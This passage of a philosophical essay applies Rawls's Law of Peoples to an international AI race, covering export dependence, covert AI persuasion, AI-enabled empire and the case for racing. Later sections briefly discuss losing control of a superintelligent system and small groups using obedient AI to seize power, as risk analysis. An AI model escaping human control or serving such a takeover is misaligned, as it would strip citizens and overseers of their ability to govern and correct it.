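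The risk to the buyer comes after the sale. If Kazanistan buys tractors from L and the two countries quarrel, the tractors keep working, at least until they need parts, but an AI system that runs on a foreign company's servers can stop working the same day. To replace it, Kazanistan would have to move its data, rewrite software and retrain staff in hospitals and government offices. Replacing a complete package is harder because each part is designed to work with the others.

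The US government announced a second way to join the program, which may reduce this problem. From November 30, 2026, companies could apply to supply only the parts a particular deal requires. A buyer could then combine American chips with, for example, its own data system and another country's models.

Kazanistan's dependence on L is not intervention as long as L does not interfere in Kazanistan's decisions. It becomes intervention if L threatens to switch off the AI in the country's hospitals unless Kazanistan opens its highest offices to non-Muslims. The reform would be good by liberal standards, but the threat would still be an economic sanction against a decent people.

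L's intentions before any threat also matter. If it sells Kazanistan a system mainly to make money, dependence is a side effect, and L can reduce it by letting the buyer keep local copies and by promising long notice before ending service. If L designs the system so that Kazanistan cannot leave, it is preparing to coerce Kazanistan later. The two cases may look the same when the contract is signed, so the terms for leaving are better evidence than L's stated intentions.

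Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration must treat the American program as economic statecraft, the use of trade and finance for political ends, rather than as a way to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They have a point, since taxpayers gain little by supporting deals that need no support. But a government that practices economic statecraft has to specify its ends, because seeking leverage over other countries' decisions is incompatible with their independence, unlike offering them an alternative to an aggressive supplier.

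The export program and the export controls also affect each other, because the same department runs both. A buyer in Malaysia now faces a license requirement if it orders advanced chips for its own system, while sellers of an approved American package may get a faster license decision. This gives Malaysia a reason to buy the whole package even if it would rather build part of the system itself, though nothing in the public descriptions suggests that officials planned the combination to make buyers dependent.

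### Covert operations and AI persuasion

L could also act secretly inside Kazanistan. Its AI could break into government networks or run thousands of social media accounts that pose as Kazanistan's citizens and argue for a change of government.

Rawls condemned American covert operations against weak democracies "whatever the merits of these regimes" (p. 53). A race for AI could tempt a government to use national security as a pretext again, since the race involves a feared rival and companies with much to gain from foreign markets.

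Covert interference also breaks the rule that officials should explain their foreign policy to other peoples. L cannot announce that it is impersonating Kazanistan's citizens, because the operation would stop working. Secrecy alone doesn't break the rule, since L can openly say that it hides the positions of its submarines, and Kazanistan can understand why.

Impersonation is especially harmful to a decent people because its government relies on consultation. If L floods the discussion with invented citizens, officials can no longer tell what their own people want. They may dismiss real dissent as foreign, or adopt reforms that only the invented citizens requested. Impersonation would do this harm even if every claim L's accounts made were true.

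The philosopher Burleigh Wilkins, whom Williams quotes, gives a related reason in his interpretation of Kant. He points out that intervention can take many forms besides invasion, and says they are wrong because outsiders manipulate a state's subjects like objects. AI persuasion fits this description well if it targets each person's fears and hides who is speaking.

Open persuasion is different, because liberal peoples have a right to criticize decent ones. L may publish its criticism under its own name and offer Kazanistan's citizens an AI system that answers political questions from a liberal point of view. The difficult case is Amodei's suggestion that democracies might provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. Suppose Kazanistan's government blocks L's service and L defeats the block. Freedom of expression is not on Rawls's list of human rights, so Kazanistan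 seems to have the authority to restrict the service, and L is overriding its decision. Many liberals will find this hard to accept, and it is a drawback of Rawls's short list. If O's government blocked the service to hide the persecution of a minority, L would have a much stronger case.

Cyber operations also vary in severity. Spying on Kazanistan, which Rawls did not discuss, is disrespectful to a peaceful equal, but it does not by itself decide anything for Kazanistan. Planting software that could later shut down Kazanistan's power grid is much worse, because it gives L a hidden means of coercion.

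Sometimes L's real target will be O. Suppose O trains its AI in a data center that it rents in Kazanistan, as Chinese companies have done in Southeast Asia. L could ask Kazanistan to end the lease, or refuse to sell the data center more chips, and Kazanistan would still decide what happens on its territory. If L secretly disables the data center, it takes that decision away from Kazanistan and damages the property of people who have not attacked L. Whether L may sabotage O's AI projects depends on the rules of self-defense. But even a good case against O would not justify attacking Kazanistan's territory, unless perhaps O was using that territory to attack L and Kazanistan could not or would not stop it.

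### From permitted to forbidden

Rawls did not rank these methods. Applied to a decent people like Kazanistan, his principles suggest the following order:

1. **Plainly permitted:** L builds its own AI, sells it on fair terms and openly criticizes Kazanistan's institutions.
2. **Permitted:** L refuses to sell chips to O, and requires Kazanistan not to pass on the chips it buys.
3. **Permitted if L keeps the burden small:** L requires licenses for sales to Kazanistan because of a real risk of smuggling, and drops the requirement when the risk ends.
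4. **Doubtful:** L sells Kazanistan a complete system that would be very hard to replace, without fair terms for leaving.
5. **Unreasonable, though not always intervention:** L's government offers AI benefits on condition that Kazanistan become more liberal or help to promote democracy elsewhere.
6. **Forbidden in most cases:** L makes the same offer after cutting off other suppliers, or imposes trade sanctions because Kazanistan will not enforce L's export controls.
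7. **Plainly forbidden:** L threatens to shut down AI that Kazanistan depends on unless it changes its constitution, sabotages its networks or secretly manipulates its politics.

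## Would lasting AI dominance be a form of empire?

Suppose L uses only permitted methods. It builds its own AI, sells it on fair terms and never threatens or deceives another people. It still gets so far ahead that no coalition could resist it, and its lead lasts for generations. Rawls described peoples as not seeking empire, but L may have acquired one anyway, depending on how empire is defined. Whether it has done wrong depends partly on why it wanted its lead.

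### Rawls's objections to empire

Rawls never defined empire, but he gave several reasons for rejecting it, one of which concerns motives. His list of the aims that distinguish states from peoples (p. 28) includes prestige and relative economic strength as well as conquest and religious conversion. A country can pursue prestige or relative strength without invading anyone, and Rawls thought such aims tend to threaten other societies whether they are expansionist or not (p. 29).

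A people may want to become richer because wealth pays for schools and hospitals. But a country that wants relative strength cares about the gap between itself and others, so it gains as much when its neighbors get poorer as when it gets richer itself.

Rawls's account of peace gives him another reason. He took the distinction between "peace by satisfaction", "peace by power" and "peace by impotence" from the French political thinker Raymond Aron (p. 47). Peace by satisfaction requires that countries not try to take territory, rule other populations, or expand to gain resources, spread their institutions or enjoy the pride of ruling. Rawls did not explain the other two kinds. Presumably peace by power holds because one country is too strong for others to fight, and peace by impotence because nobody could gain by fighting.

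L's victory would bring peace by power. The others might also be satisfied, as L could claim, because L treats them well. But their behavior would be weak evidence of this, since a contented Kazanistan would act much like a helpless one. A better test is whether Kazanistan would keep to the same arrangements if it became as strong as L. Rawls expected peace among peoples to survive changes in how well each of them is doing (p. 45), whereas L's peace might end as soon as L declined.

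Rawls also rejected a world-state, by which he meant a unified regime with the normal legal powers of a central government (p. 36). Following Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he thought it would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. Kant argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even though he considered their relations a state of war.

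L would not be a world-state by this definition, because it would have no legal authority over Kazanistan. But it could overrule any government on earth, and AI might remove the weakness that Kant expected to bring down a universal monarchy. In his day, a distant ruler depended on slow messages and on local officials who might disobey. With AI, a ruler could watch a distant population, administer its laws and fight its rebels while relying much less on either. The ruler's subjects might then have no hope of the collapse that Kant predicted.

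India is a democracy with more than 1.4 billion people, so a defender of world government could object that size does not make a government despotic. This objection has some force against Kant's claim about large territories, but it does not help L. Indians elect their government, while L's supremacy would not give the people of Kazanistan a vote.

### Having power and exercising it

Rawls drew on the political scientist Michael Doyle for his evidence that liberal democracies do not fight one another (p. 51). Doyle also wrote a history, *Empires* (1986), and defines empire in its preface, which is reproduced on the website Postcolonial Brittany. In an empire, one political society controls both the internal and the external policy of another, and so holds the other's "effective sovereignty". Doyle distinguishes this from hegemony, in which the stronger state controls much or all of the other's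 foreign policy but little or none of its domestic policy. A dependent state has still more freedom, with only limited constraints on its economic, social and political autonomy.

According to the reading notes on Doyle's book at Wikisum, an archive of political science summaries, he also counts relationships of informal control as empires, and thinks they can be created through political collaboration as well as by force.

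The table below applies Doyle's distinctions to L and Kazanistan. For comparison, it also includes superiority that L never uses, which is not one of Doyle's categories.

| Relationship | What L controls | Kazanistan's situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empire | Policy at home and abroad | Its rulers need L's approval for their laws, budget and alliances |
| Hegemony | Foreign policy | It joins L's embargoes but makes its own laws |
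| Dependence | Nothing directly | It plans its economy around the price of L's AI |
| Unused superiority | Nothing, though it could take control | It makes its own decisions |

Doyle's definition of empire requires the stronger society to exert control, so L does not have an empire merely because it could acquire one. The charge of domination is different because it does not depend on whether L ever uses its power.

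L might, however, exert control without giving orders. Suppose that L and Kazanistan disagree 30 times over ten years. If Kazanistan gets its way 25 times, it is clearly independent. If it gives in on all 15 disputes about foreign policy but on none of the 15 about its own laws, L is a hegemon. If it gives in 28 times, L has an empire, even if L never made a threat. The count would understate L's control if Kazanistan's rulers dropped any plan that L might dislike without ever announcing it.

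L's good intentions would not change whether its dominance counts as an empire. World History Encyclopedia calls ancient Sparta a hegemon because it was only the strongest member of its league, but calls Athens an empire because it forced democracies on the supposedly independent members of its own league and supervised them. Some of those democracies replaced tyrants, but Athens still controlled them. If L used its AI to install an elected government in Kazanistan and then supervised it, L would be doing what Athens did.

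Superiority can also lead to empire without anyone planning it. The Wikisum notes describe three explanations of empire that Doyle discusses, and each fits a state that leads in AI. The first is demand within the stronger society. L's companies, for example, may want Kazanistan's markets and data. The second is trouble in the weaker society. If AI put half of Kazanistan's workers out of work and its government began to collapse, L might step in to restore order and then find it hard to leave. The third is simply a large difference in power.

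According to a review quoted in Postcolonial Brittany, Doyle found from history that expansion is most likely when the stronger society is politically stable, the weaker one is disunited and vulnerable, and rival powers present no serious obstacle. Decisive superiority would completely remove rival powers as an obstacle. L would not yet have an empire, but little besides its own restraint would prevent it from building one.

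### American power since 1991

The United States became the world's only superpower when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and scholars have argued ever since about whether that made it an empire. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, concluded that the country was, overall, less of an imperial power than it had been during the Cold War. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they reasoned that becoming the only superpower does not make a state an empire, so one has to look at its relationships with particular countries.

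The covert operations that Rawls condemned took place during the Cold War, and rivalry with the Soviet Union was the excuse for them. A country with nothing to fear has less reason to control others, so L might behave better after the AI race than during it.

But rivals also restrain a strong state. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, when no other power was able or willing to stop it, and governed the country directly for more than a year. By Doyle's definition this was imperial rule, though brief. Nexon and Wright published their article while American troops were still in Iraq, and their conclusion is about American relations as a whole.

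Iraq also shows why American primacy is an imperfect precedent. Insurgents inflicted such losses that the occupation became unpopular in the United States. Elsewhere, Russia and China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If decisive AI superiority allowed L to defeat insurgents with drones and surveillance and to ignore nuclear threats, empire would become much easier to maintain. The American record after 1991 is evidence that a strong democracy can do without an empire when maintaining one is difficult and dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of what a democracy would do if it could maintain one with little effort or risk.

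Nexon and Wright also write that in an empire, divide and rule replaces the balance of power among independent states, in which weaker countries can join forces against the strongest. The central authorities deal with local intermediaries in each territory. An AI leader could fall into this pattern by giving every country its own confidential terms for access to advanced models. Kazanistan would not know what its neighbors had received, and each country would fear losing its deal if it complained. Public rules that apply to every buyer would make it easier for the weaker countries to act together.

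### If one country outgrows the rest

L might achieve supremacy through economic growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from a research organization that studies advanced AI, examines how a country could do this without committing aggression or breaking any international norm.

At present, most economic growth is roughly exponential. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. Once AI and robots can do all the work people do, a country could use its output to build more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which could be used to build still more workers, and the rate of growth would keep rising. The larger economy would then grow faster than the smaller one.

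Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. If k is 0.001 per year, and one bloc of countries starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, the bloc initially grows by 6 percent a year and the rest of the world by 4 percent.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
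| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation cannot hold for long because it makes the larger bloc's output infinite before the end of year 17. It also assumes that the blocs neither trade nor copy each other's technology. But it shows how a majority could become near-total dominance while both sides got richer.

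Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be three times the size of the US economy and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought notes that the United States and its allies already have that much, and that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

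The most serious obstacle is that technology spreads. Others can copy the new products that the leader has to invent, and the leader's own companies will want to sell to everyone. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because AI systems would do the secret research and no human researcher would be left to leak it or defect. On that view, even a small country with a head start could outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But L would have to keep control of its AI systems and protect them from theft, which is far from certain.

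If L outgrew everyone because it had better ideas and sold them freely, it would not have an empire as Doyle defines one, or the motives that Rawls attributes to states. But Forethought's analysis suggests that L is unlikely to become dominant this way. To outgrow the world, L would have to block profitable sales, giving up income now to gain a larger share of the world total. It would then be pursuing relative strength, which Rawls lists among the aims of states (p. 28). L might have a security reason to block sales to O, but not to peaceful countries such as Kazanistan, unless they were passing the technology on.

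Forethought also considers how L might make a temporary lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took control of the solar system's resources while ahead could stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology. Although nobody owns these resources, Rawls's defense of territory gives little support to L's claim to them. He argued that a people should control its land because someone must take responsibility for it and preserve its capacity to support that people in perpetuity (pp. 8, 39). L does not need most of the solar system to support its people in this way.

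Members of a coalition pursuing this strategy would also have reason to worry about one another. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together. That may reassure liberal democracies, but it would not reassure a decent people that had joined for trade.

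### When does a liberal state become an outlaw?

Rawls warned that a liberal society can itself become an outlaw state if it "pursues these interests", meaning wealth, natural resources, power or empire (p. 91). In a footnote, he acknowledged that so-called liberal societies sometimes fight for such things, and said this only shows that they may act wrongly.

An AI race without war does not by itself make L an outlaw. Rawls's phrase comes from a discussion of the right to go to war, and a page earlier he described outlaw states as regimes that consider their own advantage a sufficient reason for war (p. 90). He cannot have meant the phrase literally, because it might then cover any pursuit of wealth or power, and every country with an ambitious trade policy would be an outlaw.

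But Rawls's description on p. 90 is about what a regime regards as a sufficient reason for war, and a regime may hold that view without having to fight. Suppose L threatens to attack Kazanistan unless it hands over its mineral deposits, and Kazanistan gives in to avoid a war that L was willing to start. L is then as much an outlaw as if Kazanistan had resisted.

A liberal country that seeks supremacy for its own sake but would never attack anyone to get it falls between these cases. It does not fit any of Rawls's five kinds of society. It is not an outlaw, so others have no right to use force against it. But its aims are those of a state in Rawls's sense, and other peoples have less reason to trust it than to trust a people that wants only to be safe.

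To tell whether L wants safety or dominance, other peoples can look at decisions where the two motives would lead it to act differently. If L wants safety, it should be able to say how much superiority is enough, and it should slow its effort when O becomes weaker or more peaceful. After the Cold War, for example, American military spending fell from about 5 percent of national income in 1990 to about 3 percent in 2000, which suggests that much of the earlier buildup was a response to the Soviet Union. But the United States also kept its lead, so it may also have wanted primacy.

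L's treatment of harmless countries reveals more about its motives. If L accepts losses to hold them back even though they have kept the technology from O, safety is a poor explanation for its conduct.

These tests can fail because motives mix and change. In a passage Rawls quotes from the historian Thucydides, the Athenians give security, honor and self-interest as their reasons for accepting an empire "when it was offered" and refusing to give it up (p. 28). A government of L might likewise begin the race out of fear and, once it had won, find that supremacy was also profitable and flattering. Napoleon reportedly said that empires die of indigestion, but Rawls thought they die of gluttony, because their craving for power keeps growing (p. 29).

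### Would the winner still be a liberal people?

Rawls required that citizens, not powerful companies, control a liberal people's government, and he doubted that the United States fully met this requirement. He complained that lobbyists in effect wrote the laws passed by Congress, because politicians depended on wealthy interests for campaign funds (p. 24). A race for AI superiority could make this worse by enriching a few companies and giving officials a national-security reason to keep more of their decisions secret.

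Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power rather than between countries. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers tracked in 2022. Outside the European Union, governments have hesitated to pass new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage, and when governments have tried to apply existing laws, technology companies' lawyers have overwhelmed theirs. Chesterman compares today's largest technology companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of the world's trade and had its own army, though he concedes that they may not have as much economic or military power.

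Rawls mentioned the same company and suggested that explaining why Britain and France sought colonies would require studying trading companies with monopolies granted by the Crown (p. 54). So if L acquired an empire, a company might run much of it with the government's protection, and L's citizens might know little about how the company treated people abroad.

A company might outgrow the rest of the world even without a government behind it. In Forethought's calculation, a company with a monopoly on the best AI starts with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and doubles it every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. The essay calls this plausible but unlikely because its author expected physical capital to double only about once a year, though he later decided that faster doubling was more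 likely than he had thought. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a government might seize the factories in the meantime.

A small group could also take over L from within. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse to obey. Forethought suggests that obedient AI systems could do the work of government and much of the economy, giving a small group more control over a country than any has had before. The group might then block the trades that spread technology and use L to outgrow everyone else, building an empire with AI that a liberal people had developed.

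AI could also weaken a check on foreign wars. When L needs soldiers, it has to persuade its citizens to risk their lives, and many would refuse to die for another country's minerals. If machines do the fighting, L's leaders can start an unjust war without asking most citizens for anything. Rawls's rule on p. 91 would still forbid such a war, but citizens would have one less way to enforce it.

Government oversight of AI companies in the United States was limited in 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An honest auditor could uncover dangers that a company would prefer to hide. But Rawls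 wanted powerful companies to be accountable to the public, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty. The accord also does not limit what the president may do with the companies' systems.

The government has other powers. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Such an investigation can find wrongdoing by companies, but someone other than the government would need to investigate the government's own wrongdoing.

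L's defenders can reply that democratic institutions are designed to handle this problem. Courts can strike down illegal orders, legislatures can withhold money, journalists can expose secret programs, and voters can remove leaders who abuse their power. This view has some historical support. From the end of the Second World War until 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to conquer other countries. It exercised much of its power through alliances and international organizations, which gave weaker members some influence over it.

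That record is limited evidence in L's favor, because the United States' advantage was not decisive. It had few nuclear bombs in those years and faced a large Soviet army in Europe. The advantage also lasted only four years, while L's institutions would have to work under every government for as long as L's supremacy continued. They would work best if L set them up before it won the race, while officials still needed the cooperation of people who could refuse.

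Rawls's remedy for the abuse of power abroad was greater justice at home, including fair opportunities, a decent distribution of income and public financing of elections (pp. 49–50). If he was right, L can make its power less dangerous by spreading the profits of AI among its citizens and keeping AI money out of its elections. A race that concentrated those profits and let AI money into elections would increase L's power while weakening the institutions that restrain it.

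Even a well-governed L could offer Kazanistan only limited assurance, because the best evidence for a democratic peace concerns relations between democracies. Förster's *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice* (2012) examined whether that peace might extend to decent peoples. She found the theory sound but the evidence weak, since she could identify only Oman, Qatar and Singapore as actual decent societies. Kazanistan would be trusting its independence to a pattern that nobody has been able to test on many countries like it, or under a power as great as L's.

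## Does the threat from outlaw states justify the race?

Seeking decisive AI superiority wrongs other peoples when no serious threat requires it. People who want to win the AI race usually answer that one does, because a hostile dictatorship might win instead.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the usual case for racing assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best human experts at every mental task, is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that some other country is racing to build it or soon will. This case appeals to national self-interest, which is not enough for a people in Rawls's sense, because a people pursues its interests only on terms that others could accept.

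The strongest case that fits his theory appeals to self-defense. L is again the liberal people with the best AI, O the aggressive outlaw state and Kazanistan the decent people with no advanced AI:

1. O may gain decisive AI superiority.
2. O would use it against well-ordered peoples.
3. Well-ordered peoples may arm themselves to keep outlaw states at bay.
4. Nothing short of decisive superiority will let L do that.
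5. Kazanistan's exposure to L's power is an acceptable side effect.

If all five premises are true, L may race. Rawls's book supports the premise about arming. The other four depend on facts about AI and on how much L may ask of peoples who have done nothing wrong.

### The right to arm

Rawls thought that a society with no neighbors would have no right to prepare for war, since a government may not use an army against its own people (p. 26). The right to arm exists only because other societies can be dangerous. A government has only the war powers that a reasonable Law of Peoples allows, so L has to show that other peoples could accept a rule that permits AI programs like its own. It cannot defend its program by saying that a sovereign state may arm as it likes.

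Within that limit, the right of self-defense is broad. It normally includes defending allies (p. 91), and it would do little to protect a people that had to wait for an attack before building any weapons.

Rawls came closest to the question of an AI race in a short passage on nuclear weapons (p. 9). He thought liberal and decent peoples could easily ban these weapons among themselves, because they have no reason to fight one another. But he thought that well-ordered peoples must keep "some" of these weapons as long as outlaw states exist. The purpose would be to hold such states "at bay" and see that they did not "obtain and use" nuclear arms against a liberal or decent people. He left it to experts to say how this should be done.

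Rawls's words "some" and "at bay" suggest that a liberal state may keep enough nuclear weapons to deter an outlaw state. Suppose the liberal state has 100 warheads and believes that landing 10 would be enough. If the outlaw state can destroy 80 on the ground and shoot down half of the rest, 10 get through. If better AI later lets it destroy 90 and shoot down four-fifths of the rest, only 2 get through. The liberal state then has to hide its warheads better or build more, and it may need better AI of its own to do so, but it does not need the power to defeat every other country.

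The word "obtain" suggests the more ambitious aim of preventing acquisition. L could argue that nuclear deterrence still works after an enemy gets the bomb, but that nothing can deter an enemy with decisive AI superiority, so L would have to stop O from getting it.

That is a fair use of the passage, although Rawls may only have meant that outlaw states must not obtain nuclear weapons and then use them, which deterrence could prevent. But even if L may deny O decisive superiority, it does not follow that L may have decisive superiority itself. O lacks it whenever some country or coalition is strong enough to resist O. Keeping O from having advanced AI at all would require L to have much more power, perhaps enough to dictate O's policies. The passage does not clearly support L's having that much power, since it is about keeping some existing weapons, not acquiring an unmatched new one.

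Rawls also wanted these weapons to protect "liberal or decent peoples", so L's weapons are supposed to protect Kazanistan too.

### Could an outlaw state win the race?

A brutal or aggressive government can be good at technology. Rawls called early modern Spain, France and the Hapsburg lands, and more recently Germany, outlaw states, and noted that they were among the best organized and most economically advanced societies of their day (p. 106).

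The evidence that an outlaw state could win this race is weaker. China, the only rival close to the United States in AI, is behind in models and much further behind in computing power. It could catch up through espionage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union. But stealing L's best model would only give O the same model as L. To pull ahead, O would also have to run more copies or improve the model faster, both of which are hard with less computing power. O might still pull ahead through an unexpected discovery or by skipping safety work that L insists on.

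A clear lead might not be decisive either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others think espionage would soon erase any advantage. If these skeptics are right, L has less to fear from O's AI and less to gain from racing.

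O's aims matter as much as its abilities. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Enthusiasm for a race is more evident in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's government could be hiding its intentions, though, or could change them in response to what the United States does.

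Would an outlaw state use decisive superiority against well-ordered peoples? Russia has the clearest recent record of aggression but has not produced a leading AI model, while China has produced some of the best models but has a mixed record of aggression. So no country today clearly satisfies both premises about O. China's claim to Taiwan is still a good reason for concern, because its government would be much more tempted to enforce the claim if nobody could resist.

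Rawls required a sincere and reasonable belief in serious danger before a people goes to war, but he set no standard of evidence for arming. A lower standard makes sense for arming, since weapons take years to build and a people that waits for proof may arm too late. The standard should depend on whom the weapons endanger. L may secure its computer networks on a mere suspicion about O, because that threatens nobody, but it needs much better evidence before it acquires the power to coerce Kazanistan.

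The Manhattan Project shows that a weapons program can continue after the fear that prompted it has been dispelled. The United States built the bomb largely out of a reasonable fear that Nazi Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but the work went on, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan. Rawls considered the bombings a very grave wrong (p. 95).

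L should therefore keep checking whether O is racing, and not rely only on people who profit from the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that OpenAI has argued against some regulations, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material, by warning that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. The warning may be true, but OpenAI would have had a reason to give it even if it were false.

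### How much superiority is enough?

If O is in fact racing and would use its power aggressively, L may do what its defense requires. Under traditional just war theory, a measure must be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would work, and proportionate, meaning that its harm is not too great for the good it achieves. Rawls did not apply these tests to an arms race, but L needs some such tests because it claims to be racing only because it must. L has at least four options.

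If a liberal state (L) has AI as good as an outlaw state's (O), O cannot dominate L unless attack turns out to be much easier than defense. Parity therefore protects L while it lasts, and the main worry is how quickly it could end. If L slips three months behind and AI's capability doubles every year, O's AI will be about 1.2 times as capable as L's. If AI systems take over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same delay will make O's AI 8 times as capable. Parity is also hard to confirm, because AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that two rivals may assess the balance differently and go to war, each expecting to win.

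**A defensive lead.** L could aim to be better at protecting itself than O is at attacking. It would secure its networks, make its nuclear forces easier to hide and prepare for biological attacks. It could share most of these protections with Kazanistan without becoming less safe. But some defenses also make attack easier. A missile shield that never failed would protect L's cities, but it would also let L attack a nuclear power without fear of retaliation. L should therefore judge a defense by what it would allow L to do.

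Liberal states could hold superiority over an outlaw state as a coalition. Suppose a liberal state L has 100 points of strength, an outlaw state O has 120, and four other well-ordered peoples have 20 each. L is weaker than O, but the five allies together have 180. To have the same margin over O by itself, L would need 180 points of its own, far more than the 80 its four allies have between them. The coalition therefore protects L equally well and gives L less power over its allies. However, allies may disagree in a crisis, more people can leak secrets, and countries outside the coalition get no protection from it.

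A liberal state facing an outlaw state needs unilateral decisive superiority only if three conditions all hold. The first country to build superintelligence must gain overwhelming power within weeks or months, before anyone can respond. The outlaw state must be determined to gain that power. And the liberal state must be unable to stop it with agreements, export controls, deterrence or help from allies. Nobody has shown that all three conditions hold. Even if they do, the liberal state needs to prevent the outlaw state from winning, which does not require keeping unmatched power forever. Necessity no longer justifies that power once the outlaw state cannot restart its program, or once a group of peoples can take over restraining it.

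Rawls had a more general reason to distrust arguments from necessity. In war, he wrote, reasoning about the best means to an end must stay within moral limits (p. 96), because otherwise it "justifies too much, too quickly" (p. 102). He was thinking of the bombing of Japanese cities, where the limits protect civilians, and did not apply them to building weapons. But his advice to settle such limits well before a crisis also suits an AI race, since a government that believes it is weeks from victory or defeat will not stop to work them out.

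### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence, if correct, make racing a terrible idea. They grant that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They derive three dangers of racing from these assumptions.

The first danger is war. If L's project would put O at L's mercy, O has the same reason to stop L that L gives for racing. O might attack L's data centers and hope to keep the war limited. If O did not understand what superintelligence could do, it would have no such reason to attack, but it would not be racing either, so L would have no reason to race. L's project would be hard to hide because it needs large data centers and power supplies. If O held back because it expected to win the race, the race would be too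 close for L to spend time on safety. O's spies could also eliminate L's lead, and O would have more reason to attack if they failed.

The next danger is that L loses control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it. They do not estimate how likely loss of control is. If it happened, L's army could not stop the system, because the system would be able to defeat every army on earth.

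Finally, the few people who controlled the system could use it to take over L. According to Rawls, a liberal people fights to protect its citizens' freedoms and its democratic institutions (p. 91). If winning the race is likely to destroy those institutions, racing is a poor way to defend them.

Supporters of racing often think they have no choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

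Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because the winner still risks war, losing control of the AI, and a coup. So the liberal state should hold back if it is confident enough that the outlaw state will too, and even imperfect inspections can provide that confidence.

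If p is the probability that O holds back, L expects 10p points from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This threshold is low because the payoffs assume that being the only one to hold back is hardly worse for L than a race between both. Anyone who fears conquest by O will reject that assumption. The table changes the payoffs for the two bad outcomes and leaves the others at 10 and 2.

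| L holds back alone | Both race | Confidence L needs in O's restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −90 | 1 | 92% |
| −90 | −80 | 56% |

The middle row fits someone who thinks that losing to O would be a catastrophe but that an open race would be tolerable. The bottom row fits someone who agrees about losing but thinks the race would be nearly as bad. They disagree more about how dangerous the race is than about game theory.

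A Rawlsian's best remaining argument for racing is that a trust dilemma assumes two states that mainly want to survive, whereas an outlaw state may want an empire. If O values racing alone at 12 points instead of 2, it will race even when it is sure that L will hold back. Katzke and Futerman could answer that O's rulers would also lose everything in a nuclear war or to an uncontrollable AI. That gives even an expansionist ruler a reason for restraint, but a ruler who is reckless or does not believe in the danger may ignore it.

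Another reply is that faster progress could make AI safer. Researchers who want to control advanced AI need advanced systems to study, and future systems may do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this among the best arguments for racing. The argument is a good reason to continue some AI development, but it does not justify a race, because a race gives each side a reason to use a new system before anyone has finished studying it.

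Inspections may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected in 2024. They argued that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centers. They acknowledged that this could change if developers learned to train AI across many sites or with much less computing power. The distinction is already less clear, since AI systems that companies sell as programming tools now also help build the next generation of AI. An inspector might struggle to tell when an ordinary product had become a step toward superintelligence.

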